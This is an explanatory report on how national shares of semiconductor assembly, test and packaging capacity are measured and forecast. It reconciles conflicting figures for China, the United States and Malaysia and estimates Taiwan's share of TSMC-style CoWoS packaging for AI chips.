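# Country shares of semiconductor assembly, test and packaging capacity

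## What is assembly, test and packaging, and how is a country's share of it measured?

Semiconductor manufacturing has two parts. In wafer fabrication, or the front end, a factory builds circuits on a disc of silicon. In the back end, a second factory, often in another country, cuts the disc into separate chips, connects each chip to contacts for a circuit board, encloses it and tests it. The industry calls the back end assembly, test and packaging, or ATP. Most ATP takes place in China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and two or three percent takes place in the United States.

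Policy papers often cite a country's share of assembly, test and packaging, usually without explaining how it was measured. Published shares for China range from 14 to 38 percent, and much of the spread comes from what the analysts chose to count.

### From finished wafer to tested package

A finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, from dozens of large ones to thousands of small ones. Engineers call each chip at this stage a die. The first step is usually a test called wafer sort, in which a machine presses fine probes onto the contacts of each die and records which dies work, so that manufacturers don't spend money packaging faulty ones. A saw or a laser then cuts the wafer along the grid lines.

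Each good die goes onto a carrier. For a simple chip, the carrier is a leadframe, a thin piece of metal that ends in the pins of the finished part. A chip with hundreds of connections needs a substrate instead, essentially a miniature circuit board. An adhesive holds the die in place, and a wire-bonding machine runs hair-thin metal wires from the contacts on the die to those on the carrier. Resin then covers the die and its wires, forming the familiar dark grey rectangle. The last step is final test, where the plant checks that the packaged chip works as designed. Some chips also go through burn-in, where they run under stress to expose early failures.

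Assembly, test and packaging are distinct activities, but one company often does all three at one site, according to *Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore's Law*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Statistics therefore group them together.

The sequence above describes conventional packaging. Advanced packaging covers denser methods. In flip-chip assembly, the plant puts solder bumps across the face of the die and turns it over onto the substrate, which eliminates the need for wires and makes room for many more connections. In wafer-level packaging, much of the work happens before the wafer is cut. Other methods stack chips on top of one another or set them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. TSMC's CoWoS process, which is used for most leading AI chips, uses an interposer.

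Chipmakers care about these methods because packaging now limits performance. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially while the density of connections between chips grew much more slowly, so data transfer between processor and memory is now a bottleneck. Denser packaging lets more data move between them at once.

The definition of "advanced" packaging is a matter of convention. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), classifies about 46 percent of the ATP market as advanced. Only a small but growing part of that 46 percent is chiplet products, in which highly precise automated lines join several chips into one working unit. A country could therefore have a sizeable share of "advanced packaging", most of it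 flip-chip parts for phones, and still have no plant able to package an AI processor.

### Who does the work, and why so much of it is in Asia

Some ATP plants belong to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms (OSATs), which package chips for other companies. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China are among the largest. Other plants belong to chipmakers that do the work in-house. Integrated device manufacturers (IDMs) such as Intel, Samsung and Micron design and make their own chips and package many of them. Some foundries, which fabricate chips that other companies design, have also added packaging lines; TSMC is the main example.

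The two groups are similar in size. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the 2019 market at $28 billion for OSATs and $25 billion for in-house work. A share that covers only OSATs therefore leaves out nearly half the market.

According to 3D InCites' *Asia may still be the hottest spot for advanced packaging* (2025), US companies began to send ATP overseas almost as soon as they were making chips, because it was cheaper there. Packaging needed a lot of labour and added little value, and as Khan and his co-authors note, firms learned nothing from it about design or fabrication, so they put the plants in developing countries. Asia also had the electronics factories where most chips were going. Varadarajan and colleagues still describe conventional packaging as labour-intensive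 work with low margins.

ATP adds between a quarter and a third as much value as wafer fabrication. Varadarajan and colleagues put the ATP market at $95 billion, including $51 billion for conventional packaging. They estimate that ATP accounts for about 6 percent of the value added by the semiconductor industry, and wafer fabrication for 19 percent. The CSET report, which uses an earlier year and a different method, puts these shares at 9.6 percent and 38.4 percent. These figures are a poor measure of dependence, since every chip has to go through ATP.

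### Where the plant stands, or who owns it

A country's share should be labelled as based on either company headquarters or plant location, as Amkor shows. The company is based in Arizona, and LaPedus, in *ASE, Amkor Top OSAT Rankings But China Gains Ground*, ranks it second in the world among OSATs by 2024 revenue. Yet nearly all its advanced packaging capacity is in Asia, according to CSIS. One of its newer plants, at Bac Ninh in Vietnam, is a $1.6 billion project with 200,000 square metres of space. A headquarters-based share counts all of that plant's revenue towards the United States, while a location-based share counts it towards Vietnam.

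The US share of ATP is much larger when counted by company headquarters than by plant location, because Intel, Micron and other American firms package their own chips abroad. Khan and his co-authors gave the United States 28 percent by headquarters, nearly level with Taiwan at 29 percent and well ahead of China (14), South Korea (13), Japan (7) and Europe (5). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that less than 2 percent of ATP happens inside the United States. The same survey found that plants in Taiwan, China, South Korea and Malaysia package 85 percent of the chips that US-based companies sell.

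The 28 percent and 2 percent figures can both be correct, because one counts capacity by company headquarters and the other by plant location. A headquarters-based share is the better guide to who earns the profits and decides where the next plant goes. The risk from an earthquake, a blockade or a tariff depends on where the plants are, so a headquarters-based share can badly mislead anyone assessing it.

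The *Supply Chain Explorer* is a free online tool that grew out of the CSET report. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown project, built it to let non-specialists browse the tools, materials, firms and countries involved in making advanced logic chips, which include processors but not memory. For each stage, it shows market shares by country. ETO calculates a country's share by adding up the shares of companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, but the result can easily be mistaken for the share of production located in that country. In the documentation, ETO warns users against relying on the tool to assess where production physically happens, and explains that neither the tool nor its underlying dataset includes the location or capacity of individual plants.

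In July 2025 ETO replaced most of its 2019 figures with 2024 ones and added shares for individual companies, but some entries still use data from 2019 or 2022. The new figures come largely from a TechInsights database of chipmaking equipment. Because ATP is a service, its entry may not describe 2024, and anyone quoting it should check the year. Our World in Data's *Assembly, testing and packaging* (2023) reproduces the ATP series from ETO's 2022 release and assigns it to 2021, although most of that release came from the CSET report, whose data describe 2019 or earlier.

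### Revenue, plants or capacity

Once an analyst has settled on plants or owners, there is still the question of what to add up.

Revenue is a good measure for OSATs because they sell packaging and many of them publish accounts. It works less well for an IDM, which sells finished chips and seldom reports the value of the packaging inside them. Even for OSATs, the market total is uncertain. LaPedus cites the research firm TrendForce for ASE's 2024 revenue of $18.54 billion and market share of 44.6 percent, which imply a world market of about $41.6 billion. A year earlier, *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), from Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, put the combined share of six Taiwanese firms, including ASE, at about 45 percent. TrendForce probably used a smaller market total that leaves out many of the smaller firms, since ASE is unlikely to have grown in one year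 to the size of all six.

Counting plants avoids accounting problems but has problems of its own. The fullest list, SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database* (2026), covers more than 820 plants. SEMI, an industry association, compiles it with the consultancy TechSearch International. China has over 150 OSAT plants and about 45 in-house plants belonging to IDMs, together roughly 24 percent of the total. Leaving out in-house plants considerably changes the comparison with Southeast Asia. China has about two and a half times as many OSAT plants as Southeast Asia, which has just over 60, but Southeast Asia has slightly more IDM plants, with more than 50.

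A plant count also gives a small test house the same weight as a complex with thousands of workers, and it changes when the compilers search more thoroughly. The 2025 edition of the database listed 750 plants, and the new edition lists 70 more. SEMI (2026) described the largest additions as expanded coverage of China and Taiwan, so the increase does not measure how many plants companies built in a year.

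The remaining measure is capacity, or how much packaging a country could do. The front end has an accepted unit for this. OECD's *The chip landscape* defines a fabrication plant's capacity as the largest number of wafers it can process in a month, converted to a standard wafer diameter. The unit works regardless of the type or size of the chips or how many turn out to be good. The OECD has so far used it only for wafer fabrication, and its database does not yet cover the back end.

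ATP has no equivalent unit. If capacity were measured in packages per month, a three-pin power transistor would count the same as an AI processor surrounded by stacks of memory, though the processor takes far more steps, machines and testing time and sells for far more. Counting the wafers that enter packaging is not much better. CSIS reports that in 2020 advanced packaging accounted for 28 percent of wafers but 45 percent of the packaging market's value. On those figures, a wafer that goes to advanced packaging is worth on average about 2.1 times as much to the packager as one that goes to conventional packaging, and that average covers everything from flip-chip parts to stacked chips. The OECD adds that front-end and back-end capacity are becoming harder to separate as advanced packaging takes over steps that resemble fabrication.

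Varadarajan and colleagues, whose location-based shares put the United States at 3 percent, measure each plant's capacity by its floor area in square metres. Intel's plant in Vietnam, at about 50,000 square metres, has less than 1 percent of the world total. Floor area is observable, covers OSATs and IDMs alike, and does not depend on prices. But a square metre of old wire bonders counts the same as a square metre of the most advanced line, so a country with many large conventional plants will have a larger share of floor area than of output by value. A share of total floor area also cannot show whether a country has any of the lines that AI chips need.

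### China in the CSET figures

The CSET report lets us compare one country's figures under several of these choices. The figures are out of date, and LaPedus reports that Chinese OSATs have continued to gain ground, but the arithmetic is still useful.

By headquarters, Chinese firms had 21 percent of the $28 billion OSAT market and 6 percent of the $25 billion of in-house work. Together:

$$\frac{0.21 \times 28 + 0.06 \times 25}{28 + 25} = \frac{7.4}{53} \approx 14\%$$

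The two percentages are for 2018 and the two market sizes are for 2019, but this mismatch barely affects the result. Even if OSATs had made up 60 percent of the market instead of 53, the combined share would be 15 percent. The choice between the OSAT figure and the combined one matters more, because quoting the 21 percent as China's share of packaging overstates Chinese firms' share by half.

Khan and his co-authors found that 22 percent of the world's ATP plants were in China. Foreign ownership explains much of the gap between that figure and the 14 percent from a headquarters-based count. Of the ten largest ATP firms operating in China, the top three were Chinese OSATs and the other seven were foreign IDMs, six of them American. A headquarters-based count assigns the work done at those seven firms' Chinese plants to the United States and elsewhere.

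China's share is higher still when measured by installed capacity. CSIS repeats the figure of 22 percent of plants, which it traces to SIA, and adds that those plants hold 38 percent of world capacity. If both figures are right, the average Chinese plant had a little over twice the capacity of the average plant elsewhere, which is plausible for a country that specialised in high-volume work.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) also gives the 38 percent figure, but as the share of the OSAT market held by China's leading OSAT companies. CSET gives 21 percent for what should be much the same thing. Different market definitions could account for some of that gap, but hardly all of it. The match with the capacity figure suggests a simpler explanation, that a figure for plants located in China was at some point misreported as the share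 held by Chinese companies.

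## How is world capacity divided among countries, and how is that expected to change?

In 2022, mainland China and Taiwan together hosted nearly 60 percent of the world's assembly, test and packaging capacity, and the United States about 3 percent. Varadarajan and colleagues estimated these shares from floor area, using data from SEMI, the research firm IHS and the US government. The table also shows their forecast for 2032 and an estimate for 2019 from an earlier BCG and SIA report (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021).

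| Location of plants | 2019 (%) | 2022 (%) | 2032 forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 38 | 30 | 32 |
| Taiwan | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| South Korea | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Japan | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| United States | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Europe | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Others | 13 | 20 | 27 |

The 2022 column adds up to 99 percent because of rounding. A second chart in the 2024 report shows Taiwan at 27 percent and the EU at 4 percent for the same year, so one-point differences in this table mean very little.

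### Did China's share really fall?

According to the table, China's share fell by eight percentage points in three years, while the share of the "others", mostly in Southeast Asia, rose by seven. Most of this shift probably comes from a change in what the analysts counted.

Suppose the fall was real, and that China added no capacity at all after 2019. The world total would still have had to grow by more than a quarter in three years to bring China from 38 percent to 30:

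$$\frac{0.38}{0.30} \approx 1.27$$

Companies also kept investing in China. Varadarajan and colleagues list 38 ATP projects announced between 2020 and 2023, with 14 in mainland China, 11 in Taiwan and 13 elsewhere. Many of those plants opened after 2022, if they opened at all, so the list isn't conclusive evidence of what had happened by 2022. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a sudden decline in China.

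In-house plants are a better explanation. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2021), the slides for a webinar on the earlier report, labels the 2019 figures "OSAT", while the 2024 report explicitly includes IDMs. Adding IDMs should lower China's share relative to Southeast Asia's, since in SEMI's plant counts it cuts the ratio of Chinese to Southeast Asian plants from 2.5 to about 1.8. In the BCG and SIA figures, the ratio of China's capacity to that of the "others" fell further, from 2.9 in the 2019 estimate to 1.5 in the 2022 one.

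South Korea doesn't fit this explanation. Samsung and SK Hynix package much of their own memory at home, so counting IDMs should have raised the Korean share, but it fell from 11 percent to 9. The unit may also have changed. The 2021 charts describe the measure only as installed capacity, while the 2024 report specifies square metres. Whatever the causes of the difference, the 38 and 30 percent figures together are not evidence that China is losing ground in packaging.

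The change also affects a well-known claim by Varas and colleagues that a single region had about 65 percent or more of the world total at more than 50 points in the semiconductor supply chain, including outsourced assembly and test. No country had close to 65 percent of outsourced assembly and test, which seems to have qualified because the analysts added mainland China's 38 percent to Taiwan's 27. On the 2022 figures the two have 58 percent between them, so packaging would no longer qualify. Adding their shares makes sense when assessing the risk of a war over Taiwan, which could stop plants on both sides of the strait, but not the risk of an American tariff on Chinese chips, which would not affect Taiwan's plants.

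### Southeast Asia, country by country

Varadarajan and colleagues write that Southeast Asia has about 20 percent of world capacity. Their chart gives the same figure for a larger group that also includes Mexico, India, Israel, Brazil, Costa Rica and a few others, so Southeast Asia's share must be somewhat lower. Malaysia has the largest share in the region, at no more than 8 percent of the world total. The Philippines, Thailand and Singapore have smaller shares, and Vietnam had less than 1 percent in 2022.

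Malaysian officials often quote a much higher figure for Malaysia's share of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, 13 percent. They usually give it without a unit or a year, so it is hard to compare with other figures. If it is a share of value, Malaysian plants would have to handle at least 1.6 times the world average value per square metre. This is possible, given that Intel packages processors in Penang and chose Malaysia for its first 3D chip packaging plant outside the United States. But the floor-area figure is safer for ranking Malaysia against other countries, because the analysts measured every country the same way.

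### What a count of plants adds

SEMI's plant database is an independent check, because its compilers list plants individually and contact the companies where they can. It lists more than 130 OSAT plants in Taiwan and nearly 20 IDM plants in the Americas, in addition to the Chinese and Southeast Asian plants mentioned earlier.

The ranking by number of plants is the same as in the floor-area estimate. China comes first with about 24 percent of all listed plants, followed by Taiwan with at least 16 percent and Southeast Asia with at least 13 percent. Together they have a little over half of the plants but about three quarters of the floor area. The plants elsewhere must therefore be much smaller on average, probably less than half the size, even allowing for the different years and for Taiwan's in-house plants, which this tally leaves out. A count of plants therefore overstates the importance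 of Japan, Europe and the Americas in packaging.

The number of plants is also a poor guide to change over time. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* used SEMI's 2021 list, which had 484 plants, 134 of them (28 percent) in China. The 2026 list has about 195 plants in China, some 45 percent more, but China's share is lower, at about 24 percent, because the whole list grew by about 70 percent, partly through wider coverage.

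CSIS states that more than 95 percent of ATP plants are in Indo-Pacific countries, but the paper's analysis of the Indo-Pacific includes the United States, so the figure may be a poor measure of dependence on Asia.

The database doesn't show how much capacity a plant has for any particular kind of work. SEMI counts more than 170 plants whose stated markets include AI and high-performance computing. That group could include both plants that package AI processors and plants that test cheap power chips for the same servers.

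### Where the American "3 percent" comes from

Most writers give the US share as 3 percent, and the number has more than one origin.

An early version of the 3 percent figure covered only advanced packaging. IPC's *New Study Finds Semiconductor Supply Chain Will Remain Vulnerable*, a press release from an electronics manufacturing association then lobbying for the CHIPS Act, puts North America's share of world advanced packaging production at 3 percent. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a September 2022 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for the statement that 97 percent of ATP takes place outside the United States. The remaining 3 percent is the share of the United States alone, and it covers both conventional and advanced packaging. The council may have taken the number from IPC and applied it more broadly, or the two figures may match by chance.

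The 2024 report gives the 3 percent figure twice, once from the council and once as its own estimate, from BCG's analysis of floor area. A reader could easily take the second as confirmation of the first.

The difference between the denominators is large enough to matter. Advanced packaging makes up about 46 percent of the market. If the United States had 3 percent of advanced packaging and no conventional packaging at all, its share of the whole would be

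$$0.46 \times 3\% \approx 1.4\%$$

To reach 3 percent of all packaging capacity, the United States would also need 3 percent of conventional packaging, which companies moved to low-wage countries decades ago. IPC's figure is therefore more consistent with the estimate of under 2 percent in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), which drew on a survey of organisations that design, make or distribute chips in the United States. Measuring capacity by floor area could explain some of the gap between that estimate and BCG's 3 percent, if American plants use more space for the amount they produce. "Two or three percent" is about as precise as the evidence allows, and no policy depends on which is right.

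The survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security is more informative about the chips that American companies sell. Plants in Taiwan and China package nearly half of these chips, and plants in South Korea and Malaysia package more than a third, which together make up the 85 percent cited earlier. South Korea and Malaysia have at most 17 percent of the world's assembly, test and packaging floor area, so American companies depend on them about twice as heavily as their share of world capacity suggests. They depend somewhat less heavily on China and Taiwan than those countries' share suggests. An outage in Penang would therefore hurt American chip companies more than Malaysia's share of world capacity implies.

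### Forecasts for 2032

Varadarajan and colleagues started their forecast of 2032 capacity with the plants that companies had announced. They then adjusted for each region's labour and construction costs and for the capacity that new wafer fabrication plants would attract nearby. They describe the result as diversification, with emerging markets' share of world capacity rising from 20 to 27 percent.

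China's share is also forecast to rise, from 30 percent to 32, which is slightly bad news for an American buyer whose main worry is dependence on mainland China. The losses are mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, at about four percentage points each. The combined share of China and Taiwan falls only from 57 percent to 55.

The forecast gain in emerging markets' share of capacity depends almost entirely on Vietnam, which rises from less than 1 percent to 9 percent. The combined share of the other emerging markets falls from nearly 20 percent to 18 percent. The figures therefore show a gain concentrated in Vietnam rather than the broad spread into Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe that the forecast describes.

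The 2024 report contains enough to check whether Vietnam's forecast share of 9 percent is plausible. Intel's Vietnamese plant has about 50,000 square metres and less than 1 percent of the world's floor area, so the world total must be above 5 million square metres, and 9 percent of that is more than 450,000. Intel's plant and Amkor's new one at Bac Ninh will total about 250,000 when Amkor's is complete. Vietnam would need at least another 200,000 square metres, roughly a second plant the size of Amkor's, even if no other country built anything. If world capacity grew by half over the decade, Vietnam would need more than 675,000 in all. Amkor's is the only Vietnamese plant among the 38 announced projects. The analysts justify the rest of the forecast increase by Vietnam's low costs and what they call "growing investment momentum".

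Hana Micron, a South Korean packaging firm, has since planned to expand in Vietnam, and Samsung intends to build a $1.5 billion chip testing plant there that would start work in November 2027, according to SEMI (2026), which cites Reuters for both. Samsung's plant would cost about as much as Amkor's but may have less floor space, because test equipment is expensive. Vietnam's share is rising, but reaching 9 percent by 2032 would require several more projects of this size soon.

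In July 2025, Intel cancelled its plant near Wrocław in Poland, the only European packaging project on the list of announced plants. Intel also decided to move its assembly and test work in Costa Rica to its larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. The 2024 report had counted Costa Rica among the countries likely to grow. Both decisions favour Southeast Asia over Europe and Latin America, so they make the forecast for Vietnam a little more likely and a wider spread of capacity much less likely.

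BCG and SIA forecast that the United States will have 3 percent of world capacity in 2032, the same as in 2022, despite the five American projects on the list. The country will have to add capacity to keep that share, because the world total is growing. The analysts expect little beyond that, because they think high costs will keep most packaging out of the country, apart from some advanced lines next to new fabrication plants. Varas and colleagues found that OSATs had gross margins of 17 percent between 2016 and 2019, against 40 percent for foundries, and that skilled factory wages in China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia were up to 80 percent below American levels. A firm with margins that thin can't afford American wages unless machines do most of the work or customers pay extra for the location. The Bureau of Industry and Security recommends subsidies for automation for this reason.

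A more recent and far more optimistic forecast appears in Wang's *US chip packaging capacity to hit 10% by 2032*, published in April 2026 by the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. The article discusses the rise in the context of TSMC, Intel and Samsung's expansion in the United States. It is unclear from the headline whether the 10 percent refers to all packaging or only advanced packaging, and whether it is measured by floor area, output or value.

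If the 10 percent forecast refers to floor area, the United States would have to more than triple its packaging space while every other country added none, or increase it fivefold if world capacity grew by half. A 10 percent share by value would be easier to reach, since an advanced packaging line earns far more per square metre than a wire-bonding line. But nearly all the new American capacity would be advanced, so the United States would need more than a fifth of the world's advanced packaging to reach 10 percent of the whole market by value, assuming advanced packaging keeps its current share of that market. The forecast is most believable as a share of advanced packaging alone, and in that case it could be right even if the BCG and SIA figure of 3 percent for all packaging is too.

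## Where are AI chips packaged?

Taiwan packages most of the world's AI chips. It has roughly 80 to 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins an AI processor to its memory. That figure counts both TSMC and the firms that share the work, and it is about three times Taiwan's share of all chip packaging. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so estimates have to combine figures from analysts, investors and equipment suppliers with the locations of the plants.

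### How CoWoS works

An AI chip is usually a single package that holds one or more processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The processor and memory exchange data over thousands of connections, far more than an ordinary substrate has room for. In CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) packaging, an interposer between the dies and the substrate holds the fine wiring for these connections.

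The manufacturer first makes interposers on a silicon wafer. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* describes their wiring as flat layers that route signals and through-silicon vias, which are vertical conductors through the silicon. Machines then place the processor and memory side by side on each interposer and attach them with tiny solder bumps. The industry calls this step chip-on-wafer because the interposers are still part of a whole wafer. Next, according to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, the plant thins the wafer until the ends of the vias show, adds larger solder bumps and cuts the wafer into separate units. In the wafer-on-substrate step, it bonds each unit to a substrate. Sealing, attaching cooling parts and final testing follow.

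Most of the work of packaging AI chips is closer to wafer fabrication than to wire bonding. TSMC's product page *CoWoS®* describes three versions of its packaging. CoWoS-S has one large silicon interposer. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, with lines as narrow as 2 micrometres. CoWoS-L combines the two by embedding small pieces of silicon, with copper lines less than a micrometre wide, where neighbouring dies need the densest connections. To make wiring that fine, a plant needs lithography, etching and plating tools in a cleanroom.

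CoWoS packaging can be done with older tools, though. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, notes that CoWoS doesn't need the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which cost more than $150 million each. Liang (2026), in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, describes interposers as a fast-growing market for mature fabrication lines. A foundry with ageing equipment is therefore in some ways better placed to enter this business than a packaging firm with thousands of wire bonders.

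A country's share of all assembly, test and packaging is a poor guide to its share of CoWoS, because CoWoS is a small part of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimates TSMC's CoWoS supply for chips produced in 2025 at about 600,000 wafers. At roughly $10,000 a wafer, the price in the TrendForce article, that supply is worth $6 billion, or about 6 percent of the $95 billion packaging market in the BCG and SIA report. A country could therefore do all the world's CoWoS work and have only about 6 percent of the packaging market. The figures are not all for the same year, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that.

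CoWoS is a good stand-in for AI chip packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, took more than 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025.

### How much capacity TSMC has

The usual unit is wafers per month. Epoch AI takes its figures for 2023 to 2025 from SemiWiki and TrendForce. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives the 2026 range, citing institutional investors quoted in the Economic Daily News. The lower figure for 2027 is from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), which describes it as market chatter. The higher one is another investor estimate, reported in TrendForce's *ASE's SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). The 2028 figure is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes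 a Taiwanese news report.

| Year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026, forecast | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027, forecast | 200,000–220,000 |
| 2028, forecast | 260,000 |

If the 2026 forecast is right, capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years.

Forecasters initially underestimated the growth of TSMC's packaging capacity. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have capacity for 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, because it thought Nvidia's orders were weakening and American export restrictions would cut sales to China. By December the industry estimates in TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) had risen to between 120,000 and 130,000. In March 2026 the market research firm IDC gave TSMC's target as 125,000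 (Zeng, 2026, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*). Later estimates, up to September, range from 120,000 to 140,000.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the numbers come from a few Taiwanese newspapers quoting unnamed investors and suppliers, who may well be repeating one another. Figures cited as "TrendForce estimates" often come from press reports too, since TrendForce's news service works separately from its analysts and summarises other outlets' stories. Equipment lead times are a better reason to trust the 2026 range. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so by the summer TSMC must already have ordered nearly all the machines it could be running in December. Lead times don't support the figures for 2027 and 2028 in this way.

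TSMC does publish a growth rate. At a symposium in May 2026, it forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. Over five years that comes to a factor of at least

$$1.8^5 \approx 19$$

If TSMC's capacity grows by at least 80 percent a year from 2022 to reach 200,000 to 220,000 wafers a month in 2027, it would have been at most 11,000 or 12,000 in 2022, which fits well with 13,000 to 16,000 in 2023. The 80 percent can't be growth over the whole period, which is how TrendForce's April article describes it, because capacity at least quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

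Wafers per month also overstate the growth in the number of chips, because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC measures interposers in reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, or a little over 800 square millimetres. The company's largest CoWoS-S interposer is 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 square millimetres, and a 300 mm wafer has room for 26 of them at the very most. TSMC now also makes packages of 5.5 reticles in high volume, and at most 15 of those fit. If all production moved from the smaller size to the larger while the number of wafers doubled, the number of packages would rise by only 20 percent:

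$$2 \times \frac{3.3}{5.5} = 1.2$$

Each package would hold more silicon, so computing power would grow faster than packaging capacity. Wafers may soon stop being a useful measure of that capacity, because TSMC plans to start pilot production in mid-2027 with a version of the process that uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

### From company shares to Taiwan's share

The investors who expect TSMC to have 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026 expect its packaging partners to add another 50,000 to 60,000. At the midpoints, TSMC has

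$$\frac{130}{130 + 55} \approx 70\%$$

of the total. DIGITIMES arrived at nearly the same split in its mid-2025 forecast, with 28 percent of capacity in processes it calls "CoWoS-like", even though it expected a much smaller total.

All of TSMC's 70 percent is in Taiwan. TSMC's 2022 annual report lists five advanced packaging plants, in Hsinchu, Tainan, Taoyuan, Taichung and Zhunan. The company has since added plants in Chiayi and Tainan. Qin and Yang report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the first Chiayi plant is in mass production. TSMC's factories in the United States, Japan and mainland China are wafer fabs. Its annual report for 2025 mentions two American packaging plants only as plans.

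ASE is the largest of the other firms. Equipment suppliers told Commercial Times in December 2025 that ASE's CoWoS capacity would more than triple, to between 20,000 and 25,000 wafers a month "by year-end", which presumably means the end of 2026. Much of this belongs to its subsidiary SPIL, whose advanced packaging sites are in Taichung, Changhua, Hsinchu, Tainan and Yunlin, all in Taiwan. If ASE's own CoWoS lines are there too, Taiwan's share rises to

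$$\frac{130 + 22.5}{185} \approx 82\%$$

That leaves about 32,500 wafers a month of capacity to assign to a country. Chen and Chen, in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, name Amkor and UMC as the other firms that are expanding. UMC is a Taiwanese foundry, and Amkor does most of its work of this kind in South Korea. If none of the remaining capacity were in Taiwan, the island's share would stay at 82 percent, and if half of it were, the share would be 91 percent. Rounded, these figures give the range of "80 to 90 percent". Using the least favourable ends of the investors' and suppliers' ranges would lower the 82 percent figure to 78 percent.

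The weakest assumption in the estimate of Taiwan's share is probably the denominator, which covers TSMC and its partners but leaves out Chinese firms that package chips for the Chinese market. Each additional 10,000 wafers a month of capacity outside Taiwan would lower the share by about four percentage points.

Taiwan's share of the AI chips made is probably higher than its share of capacity. DIGITIMES expected about 8 percent of high-end AI processors for data centres to have CoWoS-like packaging in 2025, which would leave TSMC with around 92 percent. SemiMedia reported a Morgan Stanley projection that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026 and get 510,000 of them, or 86 percent, from TSMC. Amkor and ASE would supply about 80,000, partly for central processors and car chips.

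The other firms also tend to get the easier work. Commercial Times reported that the products TSMC outsources mostly have simpler wiring. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he believed no other company could mass-produce packages five reticles in size, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the call. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, buyers of the largest AI chips can only get them packaged in Taiwan, whatever each country's share of capacity.

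New plants will change the proportions slowly. DIGITIMES's *Global Expansion of 2.5D/3D Packaging* (2026) describes packaging firms adding lines for this work in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia. Taiwan is also expanding. SPIL broke ground in August 2026 on a plant in Yunlin that will begin CoWoS work in 2028. Wei said TSMC would build 13 fabrication and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

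### When two firms work on one package

Adding up company capacities can count the same AI chips twice, because a wafer often goes through one company's lines for the first packaging step and another's for the second. TSMC kept most of the first step, chip-on-wafer, for itself, while ASE, SPIL and Amkor have long done the second, wafer-on-substrate, under licence from TSMC, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026). Zeng likewise attributes ASE's growth from TSMC's overflow mainly to on-substrate packaging and to testing dies before assembly.

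The investors' figure of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers at partner firms is not broken down by step. If half of that capacity can do only the second step, on wafers where TSMC has already mounted the dies, world capacity for chip-on-wafer would be 157,500 wafers a month instead of 185,000, and TSMC's share would be 83 percent instead of 70. Double counting therefore understates TSMC's dominance in chip-on-wafer, the harder step, and probably Taiwan's too.

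The division of labour began to change in 2026. In August the South Korean newspaper ETNews reported that TSMC had decided to outsource much more chip-on-wafer work to ASE and other firms, and that packaging firms were ordering new cutting and bonding machines. ASE and SPIL are also building their own chip-on-wafer lines, with backing from customers such as AMD. Under that arrangement, TSMC would fabricate the processor wafers and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL, which would do all the packaging, so those chips would be easy to count.

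Packaging work that moves from TSMC to ASE or SPIL mostly stays in Taiwan, sometimes in the same city. TSMC's share of CoWoS could fall a lot without any other country gaining much, so TSMC losing packaging orders is weak evidence that the supply of AI chips is becoming less geographically concentrated. Orders that go to Amkor are more likely to leave Taiwan.

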